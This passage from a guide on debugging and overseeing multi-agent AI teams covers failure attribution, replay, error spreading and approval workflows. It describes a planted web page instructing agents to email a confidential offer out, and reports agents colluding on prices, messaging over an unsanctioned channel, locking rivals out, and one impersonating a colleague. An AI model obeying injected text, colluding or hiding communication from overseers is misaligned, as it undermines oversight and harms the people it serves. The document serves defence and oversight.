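
Near misses explain only part of the difference. On LongRCA, accepting any answer within five steps of the correct one raised CoLFA's accuracy from 23.6% to 36.2%. Its answers were off by 35 steps on average, so many were in the wrong part of the run.

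The definition also requires the model to judge what would have happened if an agent hadn't made a given mistake. A wrong figure at step 20 isn't decisive if another agent corrects it at step 30, and a wrong conclusion at step 90 may only repeat an error from step 12.

Telling the model how the team communicates may help. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) notes that existing methods rely mainly on the trace and don't explicitly include the team's layout. In the purchase example, a model told that the workers can't write to each other won't blame the legal worker for ignoring a revenue figure it never received.

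### Correcting one message and running again

Someone who reads a trace can see that a bad report came before a bad recommendation, but not whether a good report would have changed the recommendation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, therefore argue that developers should test a claim about the cause by restoring the run at the point in question, changing only the suspect part of the history and letting the agents continue. They point out that the MAST researchers often found checking failures in successful runs too, so the presence of one in a failed run doesn't show that it caused the failure.

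Models don't give the same answer every time, so the developer needs several runs with and without the correction. The effect of correcting message $t$ is

$$\Delta_t = P(\text{success} \mid t \text{ corrected}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{nothing changed})$$

If the unchanged run succeeds in four of ten restarts, a single success after the correction means little, because it would happen 40% of the time even if the correction had no effect. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), an open-source tool, uses a similar comparison. It regenerates one step with the same model and measures how much the distribution of results shifts.

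Sometimes no single correction helps. Suppose the filings worker leaves out the 35% customer and the legal worker leaves out the right to cancel. The orchestrator makes the right decision about the purchase 10% of the time if neither report or only one is corrected, and 90% of the time if both are. By the definition above, there is no decisive step. Causal Agent Replay can divide the credit using Shapley values, which average how much each correction adds across every order in which the corrections could be made. Here, each report would get 40 of the 80 percentage points.

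A replay is useful only if it restores the original situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this by saving 24 states of an environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. They used a fixed program in place of a model. Five copies of each state always agreed, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The copies lacked only the original run's position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, all 24 matched.

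The final result was the same in all of these tests, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't measure whether such differences would affect a model. Before relying on a restored copy, a developer can easily run it without any correction and compare it with the original. If the suspect step changed files, the developer has to restore those too. In the payroll example, correcting an agent's message doesn't restore the records the agent has already deleted.

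Replay can also produce failures with a known cause. *Who&When Pro* repeats a successful run exactly up to some point and then inserts an error. This produced 12,326 failed runs for testing attribution methods, although inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

### Tools for comparing runs

Most tools for inspecting traces show one run at a time. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that AGDebugger lets developers reset a team to an earlier message and compare the resulting branches, and that AgentStepper lets them pause a programming agent and continue step by step. DiLLS groups a long log into activities, actions and smaller operations.

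InconLens itself compares repeated runs of the same task by teams with a central orchestrator. Five developers who advised on the design wanted to see first which runs succeeded, then where they diverged, and finally the original messages. The tool lines up runs by what the team had found out at each stage, since two runs can obtain the same fact through different searches. A developer could make a simple version by hand for the purchase:

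| Checkpoint | Failed run | Restart 1 | Restart 2 | Restart 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator receives Northway's share of revenue | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The legal worker opens the page with the cancellation clause | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The orchestrator receives the clause | No | No | Yes | No |
| The recommendation mentions the risk | No | No | Yes | No |

The runs diverge between the second and third checkpoints, so the developer can start with the legal worker's brief and report. Yan and colleagues tested InconLens with a case study and interviews, but didn't measure whether it makes diagnoses more accurate.

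Cemri and colleagues offer their o1-based annotator for labelling as a Python package. They also published their labelled traces, which a developer can use to check another annotator. All these tools need the full trace. Cemri and colleagues had to leave the commercial product Manus out of their collection because such platforms may not provide one. A company choosing a closed product should ask for access to full traces before buying.

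### Four tests in order

The developer should first rule out mechanical failures such as timeouts and unreadable replies. In *MASLab* (2025), when one framework ran on a small model, more than half of its errors on two of three benchmarks came from replies in the wrong format. The developer should then repeat the run about ten times without changing anything to see how often it fails.

1. Run the single-agent baseline on the same task. If one agent fails in the same way, look at what it shares with the team, such as a missing document, an unclear request or the model's ability. If it succeeds, the team is probably losing something when it divides the work.
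2. Replace the workers' reports with correct ones and rerun only the orchestrator's decision. If the decision is still wrong, the fault lies with the orchestrator or its instructions. If it is now right, put the original reports back one at a time to find out which one matters.
3. Replace the brief that led to the bad report, and run that worker again. If the new report is right, the brief was at fault. Otherwise, look at the worker's documents, tools and model.
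4. Change the model of the agent that is still under suspicion.

The developer changes the model last because a stronger one may succeed despite a bad brief, and the developer would then pay for the stronger model on every run without finding the fault. In the third test, the developer may wrongly blame the worker if the replacement brief is as poor as the old one. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* cites an analysis of 10,000 runs in which a badly specified plan did more harm than no plan.

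The second test requires someone to know what a correct report would contain. This is often possible after a failure, because somebody discovered the mistake by finding the missing fact.

### One failed run

Suppose the team recommends buying the company, and the manufacturer's lawyers then find that Northway Foods can cancel its contract after a sale. The trace shows that the filings worker reported Northway's 35% share of revenue. The legal worker wrote, "I reviewed all twelve contracts and found no unusual rights to cancel." Most readers would blame the legal worker, and an automated method might too.

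The manufacturer runs the tests, ten times each. The numbers are invented.

| Test | Runs that mention the risk |
|---|---|
| Whole team, unchanged | 1 of 10 |
| One agent with the same tools and budget | 7 of 10 |
| Orchestrator's decision with the original reports | 0 of 10 |
| Orchestrator's decision with a correct legal report | 9 of 10 |
| Whole team with a new legal brief | 8 of 10 |
| Whole team with the old brief and a stronger legal worker | 4 of 10 |

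The single agent usually finds the risk, so the documents are complete and the model can understand them. When given a correct replacement for the legal report, the orchestrator nearly always connects the two facts. The replacement must give only the clause and its page number. If it also included the fact that the company could lose a third of its revenue, the orchestrator wouldn't have to make the connection itself, and the test wouldn't show whether it can.

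The remaining possible causes are the legal worker and its brief. Under the original brief, the worker had to report "any unusual termination terms". It opened the page with the clause that lets a customer cancel after a sale, noted that such clauses are common in supply contracts, and left it out. Under the new brief, it must report every clause of this kind, whether or not it is unusual. With the same model, the team now mentions the risk in eight of ten runs.

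The orchestrator's brief was therefore the decisive step, although the legal worker wrote the misleading sentence. A stronger worker might help a little, but the difference between one and four runs in ten could easily be chance. The difference between one and eight is much less likely to be chance.

Correcting this brief won't help with the next purchase, because the orchestrator writes new briefs every time. The manufacturer should change the orchestrator's instructions so that it asks workers for complete lists and judges for itself what is unusual. The manufacturer should then run the whole team on this purchase and on several past ones that it hasn't used for debugging. Complete lists make reports longer, so it also needs to check that the orchestrator doesn't start missing facts it used to catch.

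## Keeping one agent's error from spreading

Correcting a brief after a failed run prevents one error from recurring, but a team also has to contain new errors. A worker's misread figure harms the recommendation only if the orchestrator accepts and builds on it. How often that happens depends on how many steps rely on each other, whether the agents tend to make the same mistakes, and what checks the result before another agent uses it.

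### The arithmetic of checks and votes

Suppose the purchase recommendation takes five steps: identify the largest customer, find its share of revenue, find its contract, read the cancellation clause, and work out what a sale would do. If each step is right 95% of the time and one mistake ruins the result, the chance of a correct recommendation is

$$0.95^5 = 0.774$$

or 77%. A check after each step that catches and repairs 80% of errors leaves 1% of steps wrong instead of 5%, and $0.99^5$ is 95%.

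This assumes that the check never spoils a correct step. If it spoils 2% of them, the chance falls to 86%. Because there are 19 correct steps for every wrong one, a rate of about 4.2% is enough for the check to spoil as many steps as it fixes.

The team could instead check only the final recommendation and repeat the whole chain once if the check finds an error. If this check also catches 80% of errors, the recommendation is right 91% of the time, and the team repeats 18% of its runs. But a wrong recommendation is harder to recognise than a wrong page number, so the final check may well catch fewer errors.

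Another option is to give the same step to several workers and take the majority answer. With three workers answering a yes-or-no question, each wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong with probability

$$3(0.2)^2(0.8) + (0.2)^3 = 0.104$$

if their errors are independent. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, and the second and third workers add nothing but cost. The orchestrator can't tell which situation it is in from three matching reports. A unanimous answer is wrong 1.5% of the time in the first case and 20% in the second.

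Voting can't correct a wrong brief, because the brief misleads every worker at once. A majority of eleven independent workers would be wrong only 1.2% of the time. But if the brief sends all of them to an outdated folder in 5% of runs, the error rate is 6.1%, and adding more workers can't bring it below 5%.

### The claim that errors grow 17 times

Kim and colleagues report that independent workers amplify errors 17.2 times and workers in a star only 4.4 times. The figures are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in traces. People often quote them as comparisons of failure rates, but they can't be, because a single agent failed 53.4% of the tasks and 17.2 times that would be more than 900%.

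The same paper has a separate measure for failed tasks:

$$A_{\text{task}} = \frac{\text{failure rate of the team}}{\text{failure rate of one agent}}$$

The researchers put the ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates imply that independent workers failed about 18% more often than one agent (a ratio of 1.18) and that the star failed about as often (1.01).

The trace-based factor is also a weak predictor of which teams succeed. Its main effect is not significant (p = 0.658) once the researchers account for their other measures, and they attribute the differences between layouts mainly to efficiency and overhead. They also gave each layout a single value of the factor for all six benchmarks. With only five values, the analysis can't easily separate error amplification from the other ways in which the layouts differ. Somewhat stronger evidence suggests that amplification does more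 harm where a single agent already does well, but this result passed only one of the two robustness checks described earlier.

The orchestrator's checking did reduce some kinds of error. The table shows how often each kind occurred, though the researchers don't give every figure for the star with peer links.

| Kind of error | Baseline | Independent workers | Star | Discussion | Star with peer links |
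|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omits a fact established earlier | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 8.3% | 11.2% | – |
| Contradicts itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 9.1% | 11.5% | – |
| Drifts from the right number by more than 5% | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% | 26.4% |
| Misreads a message or conflicts over tasks | – | 0% | 1.8% | 3.2% | 12.4% |

The star reduced omitted facts more than any other type of error. Kim and colleagues report a 66.8% reduction, measured from roughly the top of the baseline range. Measured from the bottom, the reduction is 47%, still the largest in the table. An omitted fact here is one that an agent had already established and then failed to use, so the reduction doesn't mean that the orchestrator recovered facts that workers never reported.

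Factual errors fell by an average of 22.7% across the layouts in which agents check each other. But teams in the star layout solved no more tasks on average than a single agent, so a drop in factual errors alone does not show that a team does better.

The star helped less with numbers, and a wrong number can pass through several agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe an invented manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K units". A second agent orders materials for 105,000 units, a third reorganises the factory, and a fourth books trucks and warehouses. Each later agent does its job competently, but none questions the forecast. A few lines of code that compare each forecast with last year's sales could have stopped the order.

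### What one faulty agent does to different teams

Whereas Kim and colleagues observed errors that occurred naturally, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) introduced errors deliberately for *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. They made one agent faulty in each of six teams, either by rewriting its instructions or by inserting mistakes into its messages, and tested the teams on programming, arithmetic, translation and judging text. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, 10.5% in teams of equals and 23.7% in chains.

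The ranking is more reliable than the numbers. The paper's conclusion gives drops of 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchical teams under the two methods, which don't fit an average of 5.5%. All the teams ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, which are now old.

The hierarchical teams also differ from most stars. In one, two agents debate the same question and a third judges their answers. Huang and colleagues attribute these teams' resilience to the top agent seeing several versions of the same work. In the purchase example, only one worker reads the filings, so the orchestrator has no second version to compare. The result is therefore better evidence for giving an important step to two workers than for using a star in general.

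Faults in the agent that hands out the work did more damage than faults in the agent that carries it out, which is consistent with a wrong brief affecting all the work based on it. MetaGPT, a team modelled on a software company, solved 26.8% of the programming tasks with a faulty programmer and 22.0% with a faulty product manager. Another team, Camel, solved 29.3% with a faulty assistant and 25.3% with a faulty instructor. Each difference is only seven or eight of the 164 tasks, but both are in the same direction.

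In another case, a team noticed a bug in a program but accepted the same faulty code when a comment marked the bug as fixed. Such comments could mislead all six teams. A worker's statement that it has "checked every contract twice" could mislead an orchestrator in the same way, so it shouldn't replace opening the contracts.

### Copies of one model make similar choices

Voting and checking both work better when agents make different mistakes. Reid and colleagues give the example of five fraud-detection agents built from the same model. A new kind of fraud exploits a pattern that the model misreads, so all five miss it, and their agreement makes the wrong result look reliable.

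That example is also invented, but Anthropic has observed copies of a model behaving alike. Besides the 18 of 30 agents that gave a code branch the same name, several agents in a writing workshop each called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. In a repeated game that rewards cooperation, agents all adopted the same strategy and stopped cooperating at the same moment, which lowered everyone's score.

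Choosing a common title isn't a mistake, so these cases don't show how often agents make the same error. An experiment in which Anthropic asked a group of agents each to create something impressive comes closer to showing this. More than half built either a compiler or a program that renders images by tracing light. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned each other. Anthropic expects agents with different backgrounds and models to vary more.

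A designer can measure how much two workers' errors overlap by giving both the same questions with known answers. Suppose each answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 20 wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 4 questions. If both are wrong on 15, most of their errors are shared, and a majority of three such workers would be wrong about 17% of the time, not much better than one worker's 20%.

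Using models from different companies may reduce the overlap, but Reid and colleagues warn that such models often have similar designs and some of the same training data. Testing a particular pair on the same 100 questions would show whether the models differ enough to justify the extra effort.

The mixed-model stars described earlier scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than stars that used only the stronger model. Most of the mixed stars included a much weaker model, but the result still suggests trying a different model as a checker before replacing workers that perform well.

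### One lying source among four

Even when workers differ, the orchestrator has to notice that one of them is wrong. Anthropic tested a similar ability in August 2026. An agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, without being able to observe the situation itself. It relied on four scripted scouts, who each reported part of the truth, with some overlap. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered to the decision. The researchers never told the agent that a scout might be unreliable.

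Anthropic compared the agents with two simple strategies, one that trusts and averages every report and one that drops a scout as soon as reports from two others contradict it. Newer models came closer to what an agent could achieve if it knew which scout was lying. As that scout lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 still made about 85% of its routing decisions correctly, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

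The agents could catch the liar only because the scouts' reports overlapped. The workers in the purchase example read different documents, so if the filings worker reports the wrong figure, nothing in the other reports contradicts it. The designer can create some overlap by asking both the filings worker and the legal worker for Northway's yearly purchases, the first using the accounts and the second using the minimum order in the contract. This adds only one line to a brief.

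The second source has to be independent of the first, though. If the news and operations workers both take a figure from the same mistaken article, the rule about two contradicting sources would discard the filings worker's correct figure.

Telling the orchestrator to distrust unusual reports makes it more likely to ignore a decisive fact that only one agent holds. In the hidden-profile experiments described earlier, groups failed because such a fact didn't change their decision. Anthropic points out that making agents generally more trusting would reduce this problem but let more errors spread, and making them less trusting would do the reverse. When two reports conflict, an orchestrator should therefore open the original documents rather than count how many workers agree.

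### Evidence that no agent acts on

Agents often fail to act on evidence that contradicts an error. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs by six teams to find where each error entered and what could have stopped it. The typical error entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, a message or observation contradicted the error before the run failed, but no agent acted on it in 88% of those cases, or about 60 of the 95 runs.

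In 31% of the runs, an agent or tool flagged a problem, but none of the responses removed the error from the information the agents were using. A warning is therefore not enough. If the orchestrator learns that Northway's contract is out of date, it also has to find and correct every message that relied on the old contract.

Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs. Teams that acted on contrary evidence may have succeeded and so been left out of the sample, in which case 88% overstates how often agents ignore such evidence in general. A language model also labelled the runs, with high confidence in only 38 records. But the researchers compared its labels with human ones for 88 of the runs, and in 37 the error entered before the step people had marked as decisive. By that reading, a team that checks only at the end will often have built most of its work on the error.

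### Hostile text that reaches the orchestrator

A false report can mislead the orchestrator about the facts, and a report can also carry an instruction that someone outside the team wrote. Suppose the news worker opens a web page that tells any AI system researching the company to email its draft offer to an outside address "for verification". The news worker can't comply because it has no access to the offer, but it may write in its report, "Next step: send the draft offer for verification", and include the address.

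The orchestrator may then copy that step into a brief for a worker that does have the offer and can send email. This worker has less reason to be suspicious than the news worker had, because the instruction comes from the orchestrator, which it is supposed to obey. The web page can therefore influence this second worker even though it never goes online.

It is hard to stop one agent's error from spreading because a language model receives instructions and information in the same form, as text. The simplest defence is to label every report with its source and tell the orchestrator to treat reports as evidence, never as commands. This takes little effort, but it fails whenever the orchestrator doesn't follow the rule.

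A stricter defence is to limit what a worker can send. If the news worker may return only dates, amounts, links and choices from a fixed list, a program can reject everything else. A hostile page could still cause the worker to report a false amount, but passing on a command would be much harder. The drawback is that the worker can no longer report unexpected findings, since the "outside the brief" field recommended earlier is free text that could carry an instruction.

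A designer might therefore allow free text only from workers that read trusted documents. In a purchase, even the filings and contracts aren't fully trustworthy, because they come from the seller, who has an interest in the outcome.

The safest defence is for the program that runs the team to limit what the agents can do. It can restrict email to approved addresses, or deny email to every agent that has the offer. It can also require a person's approval before any irreversible action. These limits still work if the hostile text deceives the worker, the orchestrator and a checker, which matters because, as Reid and colleagues note, one malicious text can affect every agent running on the same model.

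### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | Errors it can stop | Errors it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checker | Unsupported claims and evidence that other agents ignored | Mistakes that the checker also makes | More tokens, delays and false alarms |
| Different model | Mistakes particular to one model | A wrong brief, and mistakes common to both models | Testing a second model, which may be weaker |
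| Test outside the models | Wrong sums, missing files, invented quotations | Anything nobody wrote a test for | Time to write the test |
| Saved state and restart | Crashes and chance mistakes, once something detects them | Bad plans and actions already taken | Storage and repeated work |
| Replacement orchestrator | The loss of the first orchestrator | A bad plan that it takes over | Records kept outside the orchestrator |

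Huang and colleagues tested two kinds of checking. They told ordinary agents to challenge the messages they received, and added an inspector that read and corrected every message. One three-agent programming team solved 76.2% of tasks without a planted fault, but only 43.3% when a fault was planted. With the fault still present, challenges alone raised the success rate to 70.7%, and the inspector alone raised it to 74.4%. Using both raised it to 75.0%, which recovered 96.4% of the loss.

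That is the best result they report, and it comes from short programming tasks with faults they had planted. When they inserted the mistakes directly into messages, the inspector did worse than the challenges, 67.7% against 72.0%. Without any planted fault, telling agents to challenge each other lowered success slightly, from 76.2% to 74.6%. A difference this small could be chance, but it is a reason to test a checker on correct work as well as faulty work.

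A checker that runs on the same model as the worker may catch fewer errors than its overall score would lead you to expect. Suppose it normally repairs 80% of errors, but half of the worker's errors come from a weakness they share, and the checker misses all of those. It then repairs only 40% of the worker's errors, and the five-step chain is right 86% of the time instead of 95%. The checker should also read the source documents, since a report with a missing clause can still look consistent.

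Checking takes time as well as tokens. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) proposes a safeguard that works on the messages between agents and needs no retraining, but leaves whoever deploys it to balance speed against safety. If 20 messages must be sent one after another and each check takes 15 seconds, the checks add five minutes to the run.

### Choosing what to check first

A team that can't check everything should start with the orchestrator's plan and briefs, because errors there reach the most agents. In the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, 13 errors began when someone set the scope of the task and 24 when an agent planned or delegated work. They recommend settling the requirements in a written contract at the start, so that a checker can compare the plan with what the user asked for. For the purchase, the contract could list the director's questions, including "What could the company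 lose if we buy it?" A checker would look for at least one brief covering each question.

To choose among the remaining agents, a designer can measure how strongly each one passes errors on. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, run a team on the same question with and without a planted error and compare each agent's input and output in the two runs. A simplified example with one number per agent shows the idea. If the filings worker passes on 0.9 of an error and the orchestrator passes on 0.5 of what it receives, the effect on the answer is

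$$0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$$

If the same error also reaches the news worker, which passes on 0.4, the effect is $(0.9 + 0.4) \times 0.5 = 0.65$. An error in a document that several workers read can therefore do more harm than the same error in a document that only one worker reads.

The researchers' full method tracks several types of error at once, such as false facts and irrelevant text. It was fairly accurate at ranking how vulnerable teams were under different conditions. Its predicted rankings had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured rankings, compared with 0.47 for a direct statistical prediction. The tests used question answering and three models, all from the Qwen family.

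They also give each agent $v$ a score for how much of its decline in quality is its own fault:

$$r_v = \max\left(0,\; \Delta h_v - \sum_u w_{vu}\,\Delta h_u\right)$$

Here $\Delta h_v$ is the agent's decline compared with a reference run, and the sum is the part of that decline explained by declines in the agents before it. If the orchestrator's quality falls by 0.5 but the workers' declines explain 0.4 of that, its own score is 0.1. A filings worker with no agent before it scores 0.4 if its quality falls by 0.4, so it should get help first.

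When Yu and colleagues used their method to decide which agent should receive extra retrieved evidence, accuracy rose by 19 percentage points on average and token use by 16%, compared with teams that had no retrieval. This comparison doesn't show how much of the accuracy gain came from choosing the right agent.

Tests that run outside the models are usually the easiest to add. A program can confirm that a quoted clause appears on the stated page, that the customers' shares of revenue add up to no more than 100%, and that the legal worker opened all twelve contracts. It won't share the model's blind spots, but it can't judge whether a clause matters. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, errors that broke the rules of the programming language had little effect on a team that used a compiler, but code that ran and did the wrong thing was harder to catch.

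### Restarting without repeating the damage

Once a check finds an error, the team can return to a state saved before the error and continue from there. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agents' own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56 others, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. Restarting the legal worker may help if it read the wrong contract by chance, but if its brief named the wrong folder, the orchestrator has to correct the brief first.

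A restart, like a replay, changes nothing outside the agents. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent to an earlier point would have ended the waiting but left the account with the wrong name.

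Payments are a more serious case, because a restored agent can send one that has already gone through. Ordinary programs prevent this by giving each request an identification number, so that the bank ignores a second copy. But an agent may word its request differently after a restart, and a number calculated from the text may then no longer match. To avoid paying anyone twice, the manufacturer's payroll program should identify each payment by employee and pay period and record it where a restart can't erase it.

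### Replacing a failed orchestrator

A team arranged as a star stops when its orchestrator fails, so a second orchestrator may need to take over. Wang and colleagues searched the raw traces of 58 failed runs by a team with a central orchestrator. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had stopped the orchestrator, and the surrounding program had then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The program should have reported that the run had failed. The count comes from a text search, so it doesn't depend on a language model's judgement.

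A replacement might not have helped in those runs. If it used the same model and read the same text, the filter would probably have stopped it too. The program could instead give the job to a different model or leave out the report that set off the filter, and mark that part of the work as missing.

The replacement also needs the plan, the briefs and all the reports received so far, which the program must store outside the first orchestrator's context window. Before the replacement starts, the program should withdraw the first orchestrator's permission to send briefs. The first orchestrator may only have been slow, and workers could then receive conflicting instructions from both. The manufacturer can test this by stopping the orchestrator halfway through a rerun of a past purchase and checking whether the replacement finishes without assigning the same work again.

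## How team structure helps or hinders human oversight

A person who oversees a team of agents needs to know what the team is doing, judge whether that is acceptable, and stop it if it isn't. A star layout helps because every assignment comes from one agent, the orchestrator. But it also puts the orchestrator between the overseer and the workers, so the overseer may learn only what the orchestrator passes on.

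### The advantages of one channel

In a star, the director can read the orchestrator's plan before the purchase team starts work and notice that nobody is looking at pensions. Someone can also trace a worker's action back to its brief, and the brief back to the director's request. Workers in an all-to-all discussion may never write down a shared plan, and any message can change their direction. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists clear accountability and control among the advantages of central orchestration, and describes it as particularly suitable for human supervision because the flow of information is explicit.

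The director also has only one log to read and one agent to stop, but both advantages are limited. Ten workers using 80,000 tokens each produce a log of about 800,000 tokens, or 600,000 words, which would take 40 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Most overseers will therefore read summaries or ask another model to search the log.

Stopping the orchestrator keeps it from sending new briefs, but workers that already have one may continue. A worker agent handling payroll, for example, could keep making transfers for several minutes. The program that runs the team should therefore stop every agent at once and withdraw their permissions. It should also list the actions that have already gone through, since stopping the team doesn't undo them.

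### What the overseer may not learn

The director reads a recommendation that summarises reports, which summarise documents, so a warning can disappear at either step. The risk may be greater when the warning concerns the orchestrator. Suppose the legal worker reports that its brief left out the largest contract. The orchestrator wrote that brief, and it also decides whether to tell the director about the omission.

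*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) shows how much can depend on the orchestrator's judgement. It describes a Microsoft research prototype in which the user is a member of the team and the orchestrator can hand the user a step of the plan. The researchers gave the orchestrator short written instructions on when to do this. To keep interruptions few, they limited them to requests for clarification or help after other agents have failed. They settled on the wording through informal use because they had no reliable way of knowing when an interruption was justified.

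That rule suits a user who doesn't want constant questions. But if a worker succeeds at something the user would have forbidden, the orchestrator won't ask, because nothing has failed. Magentic-UI therefore has a separate approval step for high-stakes actions.

Dividing the work can also hide its purpose from the workers. Suppose a bank asks a team to raise the profit on its loans. One worker lists districts where borrowers rarely compare offers, another estimates the highest interest rate that people there would accept, and a third drafts the letters. An honest bank could ask for any one of these tasks. Together the tasks may amount to charging some groups more for the same loan, but no worker has enough information to object.

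*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) bases one of its tests on a real case of this kind, in which the lender Countrywide Financial paid a settlement over discriminatory lending. The paper also cites experiments in which people got more help from models with harmful requests by deliberately splitting them into harmless-looking parts. An orchestrator could accidentally have the same effect by writing short briefs.

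Stating the purpose in every brief gives workers a chance to object, but it also means more agents know about a confidential plan, including any that read the open web. The manufacturer could tell its news worker that the work supports a possible purchase without revealing the price or the negotiating position.

### Steering the plan before and during a run

In Magentic-UI, the orchestrator first asks about anything unclear in the request and then shows the user a plan in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps or ask for changes, and no agent acts until the user accepts the plan. During the run, the user can pause the team, change later steps or take over the web browser. Mozannar and colleagues argue that correcting a misunderstanding before a run that may last hours takes much less work than correcting it afterwards.

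He and colleagues tested how well people can correct such plans. Their 13 participants worked at an industrial research laboratory and used language models at least daily. Each participant worked on eight questions, such as how far apart two basketball players were born. For each one, they received a plan that divided the work among agents for coding, mathematics, web search and everyday reasoning. The plans could contain errors.

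Participants answered four questions with basic tools, which let them comment on the whole plan or change single steps by hand. For the other four, they could also comment on a selected part of the plan and have the model merge or split steps. They got 37 of 52 tasks right (71.2%) with the basic tools and 33 of 52 (63.5%) with the larger set, a difference that could easily be chance. A task took just over eight minutes with either set.

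The finished plans scored about 2.9 out of 3 for including the essential steps, even though roughly a third of the answers were wrong. Approving a complete plan therefore doesn't replace checking the result. The study compared two sets of tools, so it doesn't show how much human editing improved the plans. People with less experience of language models than the participants might do worse.

Participants inspected intermediate results carefully at first, but as they got tired, they accepted answers that looked plausible. Their visits lasted 70 to 171 minutes, much less than a working day.

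In a second experiment, He and colleagues had models repair deliberately damaged plans by following written feedback. On arithmetic problems, the repaired plans led to the right answer 84% of the time when the model rewrote the whole plan, but only 54.5% when it saw and rewrote just the selected part. The gap was wider when the plan lacked a step (86% against 12.8%) and when the repair meant merging parallel steps (76% against 2%).

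Rewriting the whole plan makes oversight harder, because the model sometimes changed steps it should have left alone. For some kinds of repair, it changed almost 3% of those steps. In a 40-step plan, that might mean about one changed step that the director had already approved. The program should mark every change made after approval and ask the director to approve those steps again.

### How many requests one person can judge

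Approving every action instead of just the plan is impractical with a large team, which produces far too many actions. Users in *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) were this closely involved with one agent, editing its plan and then taking part in carrying it out step by step. The study used GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model, for everyday jobs such as currency transactions.

The ten workers in the section on team size send about 126 reports an hour. If each report follows 12 actions, the team takes about 1,500 actions an hour. If a person needs two minutes to read a request, look at what led to it and decide, they can judge 30 requests an hour.

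| Share of actions needing approval | Requests per hour | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,500 | 50 |
| 5% | 75 | 2.5 |
| 2% | 30 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 7.5 | 0.25 |

With 75 requests an hour, one person would have to answer each in 48 seconds or keep the workers waiting. Even 30 an hour is too many in practice, because requests arrive unevenly and people get tired, so 20 would be a safer limit. The 12 actions and two minutes are assumptions that a trial run can replace with measurements. Reviewing whole plans takes longer. At the pace of He and colleagues' participants, who also corrected and ran the plans, one person could handle about seven small plans an hour.

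Mozannar and colleagues expect users to run many tasks at once, limited mainly by their ability to oversee all the agents. This limit, like the orchestrator's fan-out, depends on how long agents can safely run without attention. The designer can extend that time by having agents request approval based on what an action could damage. The purchase team mostly reads, so the director might approve only the plan and any message to someone outside the company.

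If an agent wants to correct 40 payroll payments, a person could approve one list showing each employee, the amount and the reason. This is faster than judging 40 separate requests, but a wrong payment is easier to miss in a list. The program could hold back unusually large corrections for separate approval and check that the rest add up to the known overpayment.

### Messages outside the channel

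A person who reads only the orchestrator's messages will miss any influence workers have on each other through other channels, and removing the workers' messaging tools may not close all of those channels. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers with the same wholesale price, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents could message each other privately, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they could still see each other's prices on a public listing, and they matched them to the penny.

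Matching prices alone are weak evidence of collusion. Ordinary competition also pushes identical sellers towards the same price, and copies of one model may make the same choice independently. Anthropic calls the result collusion but doesn't say how far above cost the matched prices were. Still, a log of messages would have shown nothing about how the agents arrived at those prices, so the overseer would have needed a record of what each agent saw and did.

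The sellers were competitors, but workers in a team can also affect each other through anything one can change and another can see, such as a shared file or task list. In one case, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the research organisation METR.

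The manufacturer can test its own team for side channels by putting the name of an invented supplier in a document that only the filings worker can open. If the name appears in the legal worker's trace and no brief mentioned it, the information has travelled by another route. If the name doesn't appear, that is only weak evidence that there are no side channels, because the workers may have had a route that they didn't use in that run.

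### Three agents with no common superior

A shared orchestrator might also prevent conflicts between agents. In the Anthropic experiment described earlier, three agents each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and nobody was in charge of all three. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour trials with each model.

Anthropic counted a conflict as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all agreed to a solution. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the agents settled the conflict by force or never settled it. In most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models, they settled it within two hours.

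In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first won by force, and the agents then reversed this and agreed on a truce. An overseer who read only the final report might never learn about the earlier damage.

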